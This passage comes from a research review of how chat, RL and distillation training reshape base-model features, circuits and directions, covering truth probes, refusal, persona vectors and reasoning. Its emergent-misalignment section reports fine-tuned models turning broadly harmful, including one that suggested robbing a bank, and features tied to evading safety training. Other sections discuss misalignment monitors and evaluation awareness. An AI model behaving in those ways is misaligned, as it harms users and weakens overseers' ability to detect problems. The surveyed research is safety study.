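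*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about reasoning models. It describes attention heads that are active in the post-trained model's circuit but not in the original's, and switches off 5 to 10 of them at a time to test whether the post-trained model needs them. This test can't show that the heads' function is new, because a head that gradually grows stronger will appear to emerge once it crosses the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit. Goat's extra heads are a reason for caution, since they improved the base model's accuracy too. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) also compares edge scores before and after RL, and reports a rise in intensity that is consistent with gradual strengthening.

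### Attribution graphs

Attention heads often do several jobs, so a circuit made of heads can look unchanged even when the information those heads carry has changed. An attribution graph is built from features instead. To build one, researchers train transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that approximate what an MLP layer computes, and then estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

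When comparing two graphs, as when comparing two SAEs, the dictionary may fit one model better than the other. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) addresses this problem in Gemma 2 2B after an edit to a single fact. It builds graphs of the original and edited models with the original dictionary, then builds both again with a dictionary retrained on the edited model. If the original model's graph changes with the dictionary, the edit can't be the cause. A comparison of base and chat models would need the same control, and chat training changes far more than one fact.

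*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead graphs only the difference between a base model and a reasoning model. The graph's features represent what training added, and they affect one another through the base model. This is a good way to see how the additions work through existing computation. But the graph omits the base model's own computation, so it can't show how much of an old circuit the reasoning model still uses.

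### Did the choice of tasks favour amplification?

These studies largely examined abilities that the models had before fine-tuning. Llama-7B could already track boxes at almost five times the chance rate, and Jain and colleagues built the relevant abilities into their models. Lee and colleagues studied the suppression of something GPT-2 already did, and most of the base models in the cue experiments already followed cues. Path patching is partly why the studies focus on existing abilities, since it needs a behaviour to trace. The results support the claim that when a base model has a working mechanism for a task, fine-tuning tends to keep and adjust it. They provide much less evidence about abilities that the base model lacks.

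The mathematics experiments differ from the box experiments in more than the base model's accuracy, so they don't settle the question. Wang and colleagues trained models directly on the tasks they tested, whereas Goat's box tracking improved as a by-product of training on arithmetic. Wang and colleagues also counted edges instead of testing a fixed list of heads. Either difference could make the changes look larger.

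Their base model also had some ability before fine-tuning. It was weakest at two-step calculations such as $(43-7) \times 21$, on which accuracy rose from 0.9% to between 60% and 67%. Even for these calculations, 69 of the circuit's 100 strongest edges also appeared in the combined circuits for the two separate operations. Some of that overlap is general to arithmetic, since the circuits for addition and multiplication shared 51 edges. The rest suggests that a model can perform a new task partly by combining circuits for simpler ones.

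A better test would apply one method to one model across tasks of increasing difficulty. The addition tasks provide this range, since the base model's accuracy falls from 46.9% to 9.9% as the numbers get larger. If amplification depends on how well the base model already does the task, the share of replaced edges should rise as the tasks get harder, after allowing for the instability of the measurement.

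This selection problem matters less for inherited blind spots. A chat model can inherit an error only if its base model already has a mechanism that produces it, and researchers have most often found the old components still in use after fine-tuning when the base already had such a mechanism. It is still unclear whether fine-tuning changes those components' connections enough to change the error.

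## Directions for truth, refusal and persona in base and chat models

Circuit comparisons need a task with a definite answer. For broader properties, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, researchers usually look for a single direction in the activations. They usually compute it with the steering method described earlier, subtracting the average activation over one set of prompts from the average over a contrasting set. This difference-of-means direction requires no dictionary, but it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the harmful requests are also longer than the harmless ones, the direction will partly represent length.

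Researchers test persistence by measuring the cosine similarity between the base and chat directions, or by using one model's direction in the other, either as a probe that classifies activations or as a steering vector. These tests can disagree. Successful steering is weak evidence that the two directions are the same, because it can happen even when their cosine similarity is low. If the cosine is only 0.3, adding the base direction to the chat model still moves the activation along the chat direction by 0.3 of the added length, which may be enough to change the output.

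### Where models represent facts

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B base models with two post-trained versions of each, the developer's finished chat model (Instruct) and a version trained with supervised fine-tuning only (SFT).

The researchers began with factual knowledge, using activation patching. They gave the models four worked examples and then a statement to label TRUE or FALSE, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from "The city of Paris is in France" and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Repeating this at every layer and token showed that the information deciding the answer was mainly at the subject (here the city), the object (the country) and the last token.

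The base and Instruct maps correlated at 0.98 or above in both families, on all seven sets of statements. The correlations between base and SFT were 0.97 or above, except for the Mistral SFT model on negated Spanish translations. On those statements, it gave TRUE an average probability of 78% even when the statement was false, so patching could not locate anything. The results were no different on the one set that came from the SFT models' training data.

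These correlations slightly overstate how similar the maps are, because Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing them. Positions with weak influence in both maps therefore agree automatically. Individual positions could still differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then patched activations from one model into another. Copying from the base model into a post-trained one almost always had the expected effect, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after post-training, and that post-training also develops new ones.

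The asymmetry suggests that training moved some of the information or added something that interferes with the old form, since new representations alone would not make copying from chat to base fail. Suppose the base model represents "true" as $3a$ and its later layers respond only to the direction $a$. If the chat model represents "true" as $3a + 2b$, the base model should still respond to the $3a$ and ignore the rest. Copying from chat to base would fail if the chat model had moved to something like $a + 3b$, or if $b$ disrupted the base model's later layers. The chat model could still use the old form, because its later layers started as copies of the base model's. A change in the overall scale of the activations could also explain the asymmetry.

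### Truth directions transfer

Du and colleagues computed truth directions from sets of true and false statements, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. The base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama had highly similar directions. To test transfer, the researchers built each direction from five sets of statements and used it on a sixth, both to classify statements and to switch the model's answer. A steering score of 1 would mean a complete switch between TRUE and FALSE. The results for Llama were:

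| Test statements | Base probe on base | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct | Steering Instruct with its own direction | Steering Instruct with the base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
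| Element symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On Instruct, the Llama base probe was at most 2.3 points worse than Instruct's own probe, and it was better on three of the six sets. For Mistral, the base probe ranged from 0.2 points worse to 4.7 points better. On statements about cities, the Llama base probe was 81% accurate on the base model and 96% accurate on Instruct. Fine-tuning seems to have separated true and false city statements more widely along a direction that already existed.

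The test statements were short and unambiguous, so the results may not extend to harder claims. A truth direction represents what the model treats as true, which can differ from what is true. If the base model learned a common misconception in pretraining, even a perfect probe would label it true, in the base model and in any fine-tuned version that kept the misconception.

Post-trained models also differ from their base models in how confident they are. Du and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons, which raise or lower the model's confidence without changing which token ranks first, explain this difference. They picked ten such neurons in each model and compared five pairs of base and post-trained models. In each pair, eight to ten of the neurons were the same and had very similar properties, so these neurons can't account for the change in confidence.

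### Refusal directions mostly do not

Du and colleagues found a different result for refusal. They computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. In Llama, the base direction had very low cosine similarity with the SFT and Instruct directions. They then added each direction to the activations while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and counted the answers that opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

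| Model | Refusals without steering | With its own direction | With the base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 1% | 59% | (same) |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The base direction had almost no effect on the finished Llama and Gemma chat models, and their ordinary refusals hardly depended on it. The smaller Qwen model is an intermediate case, because the base direction induced some refusals in it and its ordinary refusals depended heavily on that direction.

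The Llama SFT model is the main exception. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT made it prone to refuse, and that later preference training reduced this tendency in Instruct. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the SFT model is a separate fine-tune of the same base on the public Tulu 3 data, not an earlier stage of Instruct.

The SFT model's refusal direction made Instruct refuse 98% of harmless requests, almost as many as Instruct's own direction did. The two models were trained from the same base on different data, but their refusal directions were nearly interchangeable for inducing refusal. Neither closely matched the direction computed from the base. Perhaps the base model's structure left one easy way to strengthen refusal, or both training sets taught similar apologetic openings.

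Some of the mismatch with the base model may come from the method. The researchers chose the most effective layer and token position for each model. In Llama, they used the fourth-last token for the base model and the last token for Instruct, and the prompt templates also differed. They also added each direction at its original length, so a short base direction could seem ineffective even if it pointed the right way. Testing each direction at several strengths would show whether it was too short or pointed the wrong way.

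### Refusal before fine-tuning

For transfer from chat to base, Du and colleagues rely on an earlier study, *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), which gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. According to the study's summary, both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests. The models therefore already had some tendency to refuse harmful requests before chat training.

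In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's refusal direction made the base model refuse more often, and the base model's own refusals depended on the same direction. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthens a mechanism these models already had.

Du and colleagues tested the same Qwen and Gemma pairs and concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction. The two teams interpret their measurements differently, but the measurements are compatible because one team moved directions from chat to base and the other from base to chat.

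If a refusal direction transfers better from the chat model to the base model than the reverse, the reason may be that a difference of means can mix two concepts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) cites research finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different axes. Suppose $h$ ("this topic is harmful") and $r$ ("decline") are orthogonal unit vectors. If harmful and harmless requests differ by $3h + 0.5r$ in the base model and by $0.5h + 3r$ in the chat model, the two directions have a cosine of about 0.32. Adding the chat direction to the base model supplies three units of $r$, but adding the base direction to the chat model supplies only half a unit. Transfer would work from chat to base and mostly fail from base to chat, even though both models have the same $r$ and use it in the same way.

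On this account, training mainly strengthened the link from harmful requests to declining. The feature-drift results on Gemma 2 2B are consistent with this. Latents from a base dictionary partly matched the chat model's refusal direction, but they mostly weren't the ones active in the base model. So for refusal, claim 1 (the same features exist) could be true while claim 2 (they fire on the same inputs) is false.

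LLaMA 1 fits the pattern less well. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly, or by saying it did not understand or could not help. Steering it with its own refusal direction often produced more of these "incompetent" refusals. Refusals by its chat version, Vicuna, depended on Vicuna's direction, not the base model's. Kissane and colleagues think fine-tuning may have changed the mechanism more in this model, but also note that LLaMA 1 was less capable in general and sometimes just repeated the instruction.

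LLaMA 1 also differs from the others in its pretraining data, which predate ChatGPT. Readers of the post questioned whether newer base models are pure predictors of internet text. Qwen2's developers included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining, and Qwen 1.5 may have had similar data. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data. In a further check, Pythia 12B, which was trained on an older public collection, refused 13% of harmful requests. Some of the refusal in recent base models may therefore come from chat-like data that their developers included in pretraining.

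### Persona vectors across training stages

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the same method to character traits such as sycophancy and called the results persona vectors. A model answers questions under two instructions, one that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it. A second model scores the answers, and only those that clearly follow their instruction count towards the two averages. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use persona vectors to screen training data as well as to steer models. They measure how far each training example would push a model along a vector, which lets them flag examples that ordinary content filters miss.

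Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether these directions come from pretraining. They used 17 checkpoints of the Olmo 3 7B base model and four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex who had a given trait and asked what Alex would do. They then added each checkpoint's vector to the finished base model and to its SFT, DPO and RL versions.

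In Olmo 3, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, long before the model saw chat-like data in midtraining. These early vectors also steered the fully post-trained model. Vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better. Evil reached its full effect early, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Post-training, mainly the DPO stage, made evil and sycophancy harder to elicit.

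The researchers repeated the work on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model. Most of the results held, but evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version. How well a trait transfers can therefore differ between model families.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". They have good evidence for a pretraining origin, since a roughly similar direction existed early and still influences the chat model. But the evidence doesn't show that the direction stayed the same. The earliest vectors worked even though their cosine with the final base vectors was only about 0.3. Their content also changed as pretraining went on, with the answers behind the evil vector including more harm done for pleasure.

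### The direction of the assistant character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that distinguishes a chat model's default character from the others it can play. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to take on 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost. They collected 1,200 answers for each role and averaged the activations over the answers that sufficiently expressed it. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it behaves normally, minus the average over the roles it played fully.

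Between 4 and 19 dimensions explained 70% of the variation among roles, depending on the model. The default assistant was near one end of the largest dimension, close to roles such as consultant and reviewer. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other end.

To see whether this arrangement predates chat training, the researchers ran the Gemma chat model's answers through the Gemma base model. The main dimensions were nearly identical in the two models, which is evidence that they represent character in a similar way. But the base model was processing text that the chat model had written, so the comparison shows that it can distinguish the roles but doesn't show whether it would produce the same characters itself.

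Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the assistant axis from their chat versions as the base models completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions described therapists, consultants and other helpful people more often, and mentioned spiritual purposes less often. They conclude that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. The same direction therefore has related but different meanings in base and chat models.

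As with refusal, this transfer was from the chat model to the base model. Testing the reverse would require computing an axis from the base model, which has no default assistant to compare with other characters.

The assistant direction also varies within one model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed it in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Its cosine with the English direction averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili. Two separate runs in English agreed at 0.969 and two in Swahili at 0.886. If the noise in the runs is independent, two estimates of one identical direction should have a cosine of about

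$$\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886} \approx 0.93.$$

The Swahili figure is far below this, so most of the difference is real. Few comparisons of base and chat directions report repeat runs, which makes a moderately low cosine hard to interpret. The language result also means a detector developed in English could be much less sensitive in Swahili.

### Harmful training strengthens old features

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from OpenAI, found this in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on incorrect advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model suggested robbing a bank.

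The OpenAI team looked for the cause with the SAE it had trained on the base version of GPT-4o. It ran the chat model on the same prompts before and after the harmful training and ranked the latents by how much their activation increased. It then steered with the top 1,000 and identified the ten with the strongest effects on behaviour. The team called the most influential one the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining documents, this latent fired on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in conversations it fired on requests for the model to adopt such a character. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour.

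This latent kept a related meaning through chat training and a second round of fine-tuning. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, but this result is partly circular because the team had chosen latents that rose in nine of those misaligned models. In a more persuasive test with mixed data, the latent's activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

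OpenAI's team notes that it studied brief fine-tuning and already knew what behaviour to look for. Because the team used a base-model dictionary, its results also can't show how often post-training creates a new harmful persona.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of four open models strengthened features for deception, sarcasm and personas used to get around safety training, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. When they searched a million web documents for text associated with the harmful features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This is consistent with the features originating in pretraining, although matching documents to features doesn't prove that those documents produced them.

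Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used such directions to monitor models during finetuning. They started with four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the study covers further training rather than the step from base to chat. Before finetuning, they computed seven directions, including ones for honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint, they measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction, and used a small statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these shifts.

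On three datasets not used to build it, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it gave a warning at least as early as the behavioural test did. Harmless training could also move the activations a long way, so the monitor needed the pattern across all seven traits rather than the overall distance alone. Nghiem and colleagues warn that a different architecture, training method or starting model may require recalibration. The old directions can remain useful even if the alarm threshold changes.

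### One detector for many descendants

If a direction persists, developers can build a detector on the base model and reuse it on every model fine-tuned from it. The truth probes are the best evidence that this can work. For other properties, it may be better to build the detector after the first stage of fine-tuning.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed a direction in Olmo 3 models for whether the model is being tested, using 16 pairs of prompts that contrasted a real user with an AI evaluator. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the post-trained models' directions in the 7B family and 0.83 in the 32B family. Among the SFT, DPO and Think stages, every cosine was at least 0.998. The direction also distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better after SFT than before. A detector built on the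 SFT model should therefore work better on the later stages than one built on the base model. However, Olmo's stages are trained in sequence, and directions may agree less closely between models fine-tuned separately from the same base.

A direction can stay stable while its link to behaviour changes. In the same models, steering had a larger effect on behaviour at each successive stage, even though the direction barely changed after SFT. On individual prompts, the detector's score also had almost no correlation with whether the model mentioned being tested, so a detector can still measure an internal state but be a poor predictor of what the model will do.

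A shared detector is convenient, but it may miss the same things in every descendant. On scientific facts, the Llama base probe misclassified 22% of statements in the SFT model and 19% in Instruct. About 4% of the statements would be misclassified in both models if the errors were independent, and 19% if they overlapped completely. Du and colleagues report accuracies but not the overlap, so their results can't show which figure is closer. Building a separate truth probe on each sibling might not help much, because the probes would have nearly the same direction.

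Refusal creates a different problem, because a detector built on the base model would respond only weakly to the signal that matters most in the chat model. A detector built on a sibling model, fine-tuned from the same base, could work much better, as the SFT model's refusal direction did in the Instruct model. To find errors that both kinds of detector share, developers would need checks that don't depend on the base model, such as behavioural tests with independently verified answers.

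## What reasoning training adds to a base model

Chat training mostly changes how a model responds, while reasoning training also changes which problems it can solve. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model Llama-3.1-8B solved 32% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, and a version trained to reason solved 94%. This large gain makes reasoning training the hardest test of whether a base model's features and circuits persist.

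Besides RL, developers use distillation, a form of SFT in which the model learns to imitate long worked solutions written by a stronger reasoning model, the teacher. Many open reasoning models are distilled, including several that DeepSeek made from Llama and Qwen base models with R1 as the teacher. Much of the evidence about the internals of reasoning models comes from distilled models.

### How much of the compute goes into RL

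Post-training was once small compared with pretraining, as it was for Olmo 3 Think, but some developers now use far more compute for it. In early 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* announced a coding model built on the same pretrained model as its predecessor, but with RL scaled 20 times further. The new model's post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. Its launch graphic attributed about 85% of the model's total compute to Cursor's own additional training and RL, according to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*. The rest went into the base, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Cursor first continued pretraining on a large collection of code. The 85% includes that pretraining, so RL's share is lower by an unknown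 amount.

Cursor's figures may not be typical, because it builds on other developers' base models for one purpose. The AI industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe the leading laboratories as intensely focused on scaling RL compute, but the research institute Epoch AI calls the data on RL scaling thin.

RL's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in operations or in money. Epoch AI assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5% to 20%, because RL spends much of its time generating text. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation costs twice as much in RL as in pretraining, so if the two stages used equal numbers of operations, RL would account for two-thirds of the cost.

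*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used small models to study how best to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. If larger models follow the same pattern, RL's share will keep growing with budgets.

An RL run could use more compute than pretraining and still leave most of the base model's features in place. In RL, a model may write thousands of tokens in an attempt and learn only whether the final answer was right, while in pretraining it gets a correction on every token. Researchers therefore can't infer the amount of internal change from compute alone and have to look inside the models to measure it.

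### A base-model direction that triggers backtracking

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution and try another approach, typically after writing "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) examines where this backtracking comes from in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

They collected the distilled model's solutions to 300 prompts and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They ran the same text through both models and computed a difference-of-means direction in each. For the positive examples, they used tokens about 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. A direction computed from these earlier tokens is more likely to reflect what leads the model to backtrack than to reflect the word "Wait" itself.

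Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model at layer 10 increased backtracking about as much as adding the distilled model's own direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

The base direction did not work simply by raising the probability of "wait" or "but". When Ward and colleagues projected it onto the model's output vocabulary, those words did not score especially high. They scored higher for directions from later layers, but those directions were less effective for steering.

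This is good evidence for claim 1 (the same features exist in both models) and against claim 3 (the same circuits use them). Both models represent something that tends to precede backtracking, but only the distilled model's later layers use it to produce backtracking. However, the base model was processing text written by the distilled model, so the experiment doesn't show how often the base model would represent the same thing when writing its own text.

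The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It was active across much of the text, even where the model didn't backtrack, and was sometimes absent where it did. It worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, and even random noise made the distilled model write "Wait" somewhat more often. Ward and colleagues suspect that several such signals combine to trigger backtracking. They studied one distilled model and present the result as an existence proof.

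### What changes in the feed-forward layers

The transcoder adapters mentioned earlier give a broader view of what distillation changes. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues modelled only the change in the MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers. They kept the reasoning model's attention and embeddings, put back the base model's MLP layers, and added a small sparse dictionary $T_\ell$ beside each one:

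$$\hat h_\ell = \hat h'_\ell + \text{MLP}^{\text{base}}_\ell(\hat h'_\ell) + T_\ell(\hat h'_\ell),$$

where $\hat h'_\ell$ is the residual stream after attention at layer $\ell$. They trained only the dictionaries, rewarding them for matching the reasoning model's activations and predictions while using few features. Whatever an adapter learns must therefore make up for something that fine-tuning changed.

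The adapters needed an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per token, while dictionaries that reproduce a whole MLP layer typically use 20 to 200. With 0.1 active features per token, the adapted model's top-ranked next token differed from that of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at 13.6% of positions, compared with 39.2% for the base model. For the larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the adapted model nearly matched the reasoning model's accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

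This makes the change in the MLP layers look like a sparse addition to the base model's computation, but the change still matters. Hu and colleagues also tested a hybrid without the adapters, which combined the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's attention with its base model's MLP layers. It barely reasoned, averaging 29.4% on the four benchmarks and writing about 1,240 tokens per answer, compared with 55.2% and 7,220 tokens with one of the adapters. Worked examples in the prompt didn't help, and neither did retraining the layers that rescale activations.

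The hybrid's score overstates how much reasoning ability the new attention lacks on its own. The researchers cut off about 32% of its answers because they had become repetitive. Adding 811 adapter features that fire on the prompt's formatting raised accuracy to 46.5%, although the answers still averaged only 1,500 tokens. These few features recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy that the full adapter adds, which suggests that much of the hybrid's failure came from a mismatch between its parts. The experiment shows that the new attention isn't enough without the MLP changes, but it doesn't test whether the new MLP layers would work with the old attention.

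Hu and colleagues then used a language model to sort the features of the 7-billion-parameter pair's adapter. Only about 9% related to distinctive reasoning behaviour, such as hesitating or revisiting an assumption. The others mostly resembled features found in ordinary language models. To see what each group did, the researchers removed it from the full adapter:

| Features removed | Share of adapter features | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in answer length (tokens) |
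|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behaviour | 9% | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| Mathematics, science and code | 37% | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| General language | 48% | −2.7 | −2,240 |

They emphasise that reasoning features mainly affect length, while the other groups affect accuracy more per token added or removed. But reasoning features had the largest total effect on accuracy, despite being the smallest group. The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the groups with confidence. One benchmark has only 30 questions, so consistently getting one more right would move the four-benchmark average by 0.8 points.

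The clearest result comes from an attribution graph for a problem on which the model correctly reached 70 and then wrote "Wait". The word came mainly from adapter features that promote hesitation words. These features took input from the formatting features and the base model's own computation, with almost no input from other adapter features. Nothing in the graph linked the hesitation to the answer 70 or to a newly learned way of checking it. The base model's MLP layers may do some checking, but the graph cannot show this.

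The hesitation and formatting features together number about 5,600, or 2.5% of the adapter. Removing them cut the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy held up on three benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest. Adding only these two sets of features to the hybrid brought "wait" back to 5.5 per thousand tokens. Adding the formatting features alone gave 0.2, and adding the hesitation features alone gave 1.5.

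This agrees with Ward and colleagues' finding that distillation attaches a new response to signals the base model already has. But an adapter feature only marks inputs on which an MLP layer's output has changed, so it can't show whether the concept behind the change is new. Both studies of hesitation also used distilled models, so neither shows how RL produces backtracking.

### SFT and RL from the same base

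To compare SFT with RL directly, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained both kinds of model from the same base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They did this for Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B and repeated the feature analysis on a Llama chat model. They then trained a crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together and scored each latent by how much of its total direction length belonged to each model:

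$$\text{MAS}_m = \frac{\lVert d^{\,m}\rVert_1}{\lVert d^{\,\text{base}}\rVert_1 + \lVert d^{\,\text{SFT}}\rVert_1 + \lVert d^{\,\text{RL}}\rVert_1}.$$

In two-model crosscoders, which compared each trained model with the base, most latents were shared. SFT added many latents that belonged almost entirely to the SFT model, and some base latents nearly disappeared. RL caused few changes of either kind. The three-model crosscoder, where a latent shared equally by all three models scores one-third for each, showed the same difference between SFT and RL.

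Shi and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which can make shared concepts look exclusive to one model, so their counts of SFT-specific features are unreliable. Their comparison of SFT with RL is more reliable because they used the same penalty for both, but the penalty may still exaggerate the difference. A concept that SFT strengthened somewhat more than RL could appear exclusive to the SFT model and shared in the RL model.

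The SFT and RL runs used the same problems but differed in more than the training method. The SFT model imitated solutions by Qwen3-32B, while the RL model learned from its own, and the learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT. On a commonsense test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 30.1% after SFT and 76.1% after RL. The large drop after SFT suggests that it disrupted the model, and some of the SFT-specific latents may result from that disruption. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct solutions, with a smaller learning rate, would show whether the difference comes from SFT itself.

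Shi and colleagues also report that a model's distinctive features stabilize early in SFT but keep changing during RL. They trained a separate crosscoder at each of five checkpoints and compared the 50 most model-specific latents from each. This evidence is weak because, as they note, separately trained crosscoders can learn different latents. Also, if RL produces few strongly specific latents, its top 50 will be nearly tied, and a little noise could reorder them.

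They then looked for features behind RL's gains outside mathematics, using questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They found 50 such features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Turning them off in the RL models made 14% to 46% of the answers wrong, and amplifying them in the base models corrected 13% to 56%.

Some of these effects may be less specific to the amplified features than they appear. The base model had failed every question in the amplification test, so any change to its answers could only raise its score. On a test with four options per question, random guessing would correct 25%, and amplifying the features corrected 36% for Qwen3-4B and 12.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The 56% corrected on a set of elementary science questions is much harder to explain by guessing. Amplifying an equal number of random features would give a better baseline than chance.

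### Steering a base model towards reasoning

If RL mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, a base model should be able to reason well once something else controls when those abilities are used. Venhoff and colleagues tested this on nine pairs of models, running each base model alongside its reasoning version.

The researchers first trained very small SAEs on the average activations of sentences in the reasoning models' solutions. These SAEs sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories per model, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a steering vector in the base model. The base model then wrote the solution. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, they used the reasoning model's activations to identify the category and steered the base model with that category's vector.

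The steered base models recovered about 76% of the gap in accuracy for the four RL-trained models but only 11% for the other five, which were distilled or trained with SFT followed by RL. The RL-trained models needed steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Three of the reasoning models started from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, so they provide the fairest comparison:

| Reasoning model | Training | Grade-school problems | MATH500 | Held-out problems |
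|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29% | 14% | 16% |

The percentages are the share of each gap that steering closed. Steering closed essentially none of the gap for the distilled Llama that Ward and colleagues studied, which fits their finding that even the distilled model's own backtracking direction had no effect in the base model.

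On two of the RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, compared with 20% to 28% for controls that used random categories at the right positions. Random vectors lowered accuracy. The base model must therefore respond usefully to these particular directions.

The controls don't show that the base model supplied all of the reasoning. The reasoning model processed every step and identified the positions where it would continue differently, and those positions often matter for getting the answer right. The steering vectors were also trained to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens. Some of the gap may not involve reasoning, since base models often format answers badly when the prompt has no examples, and steering could fix that.

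Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL teaches models when to use existing mechanisms, whereas distillation also adds new ones. They note that their steering method may not capture what distillation changes. The claim in the paper's title about "thinking models" therefore applies best to models trained with RL alone. If distillation copies mechanisms from a teacher, models fine-tuned from different bases could share blind spots because they had the same teacher.

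### Whether RL makes new problems solvable

A reasoning model's higher accuracy doesn't show that its base model couldn't solve the same problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore gave each model many attempts and used pass@k, the share of problems that it solves at least once in $k$ tries. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

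$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

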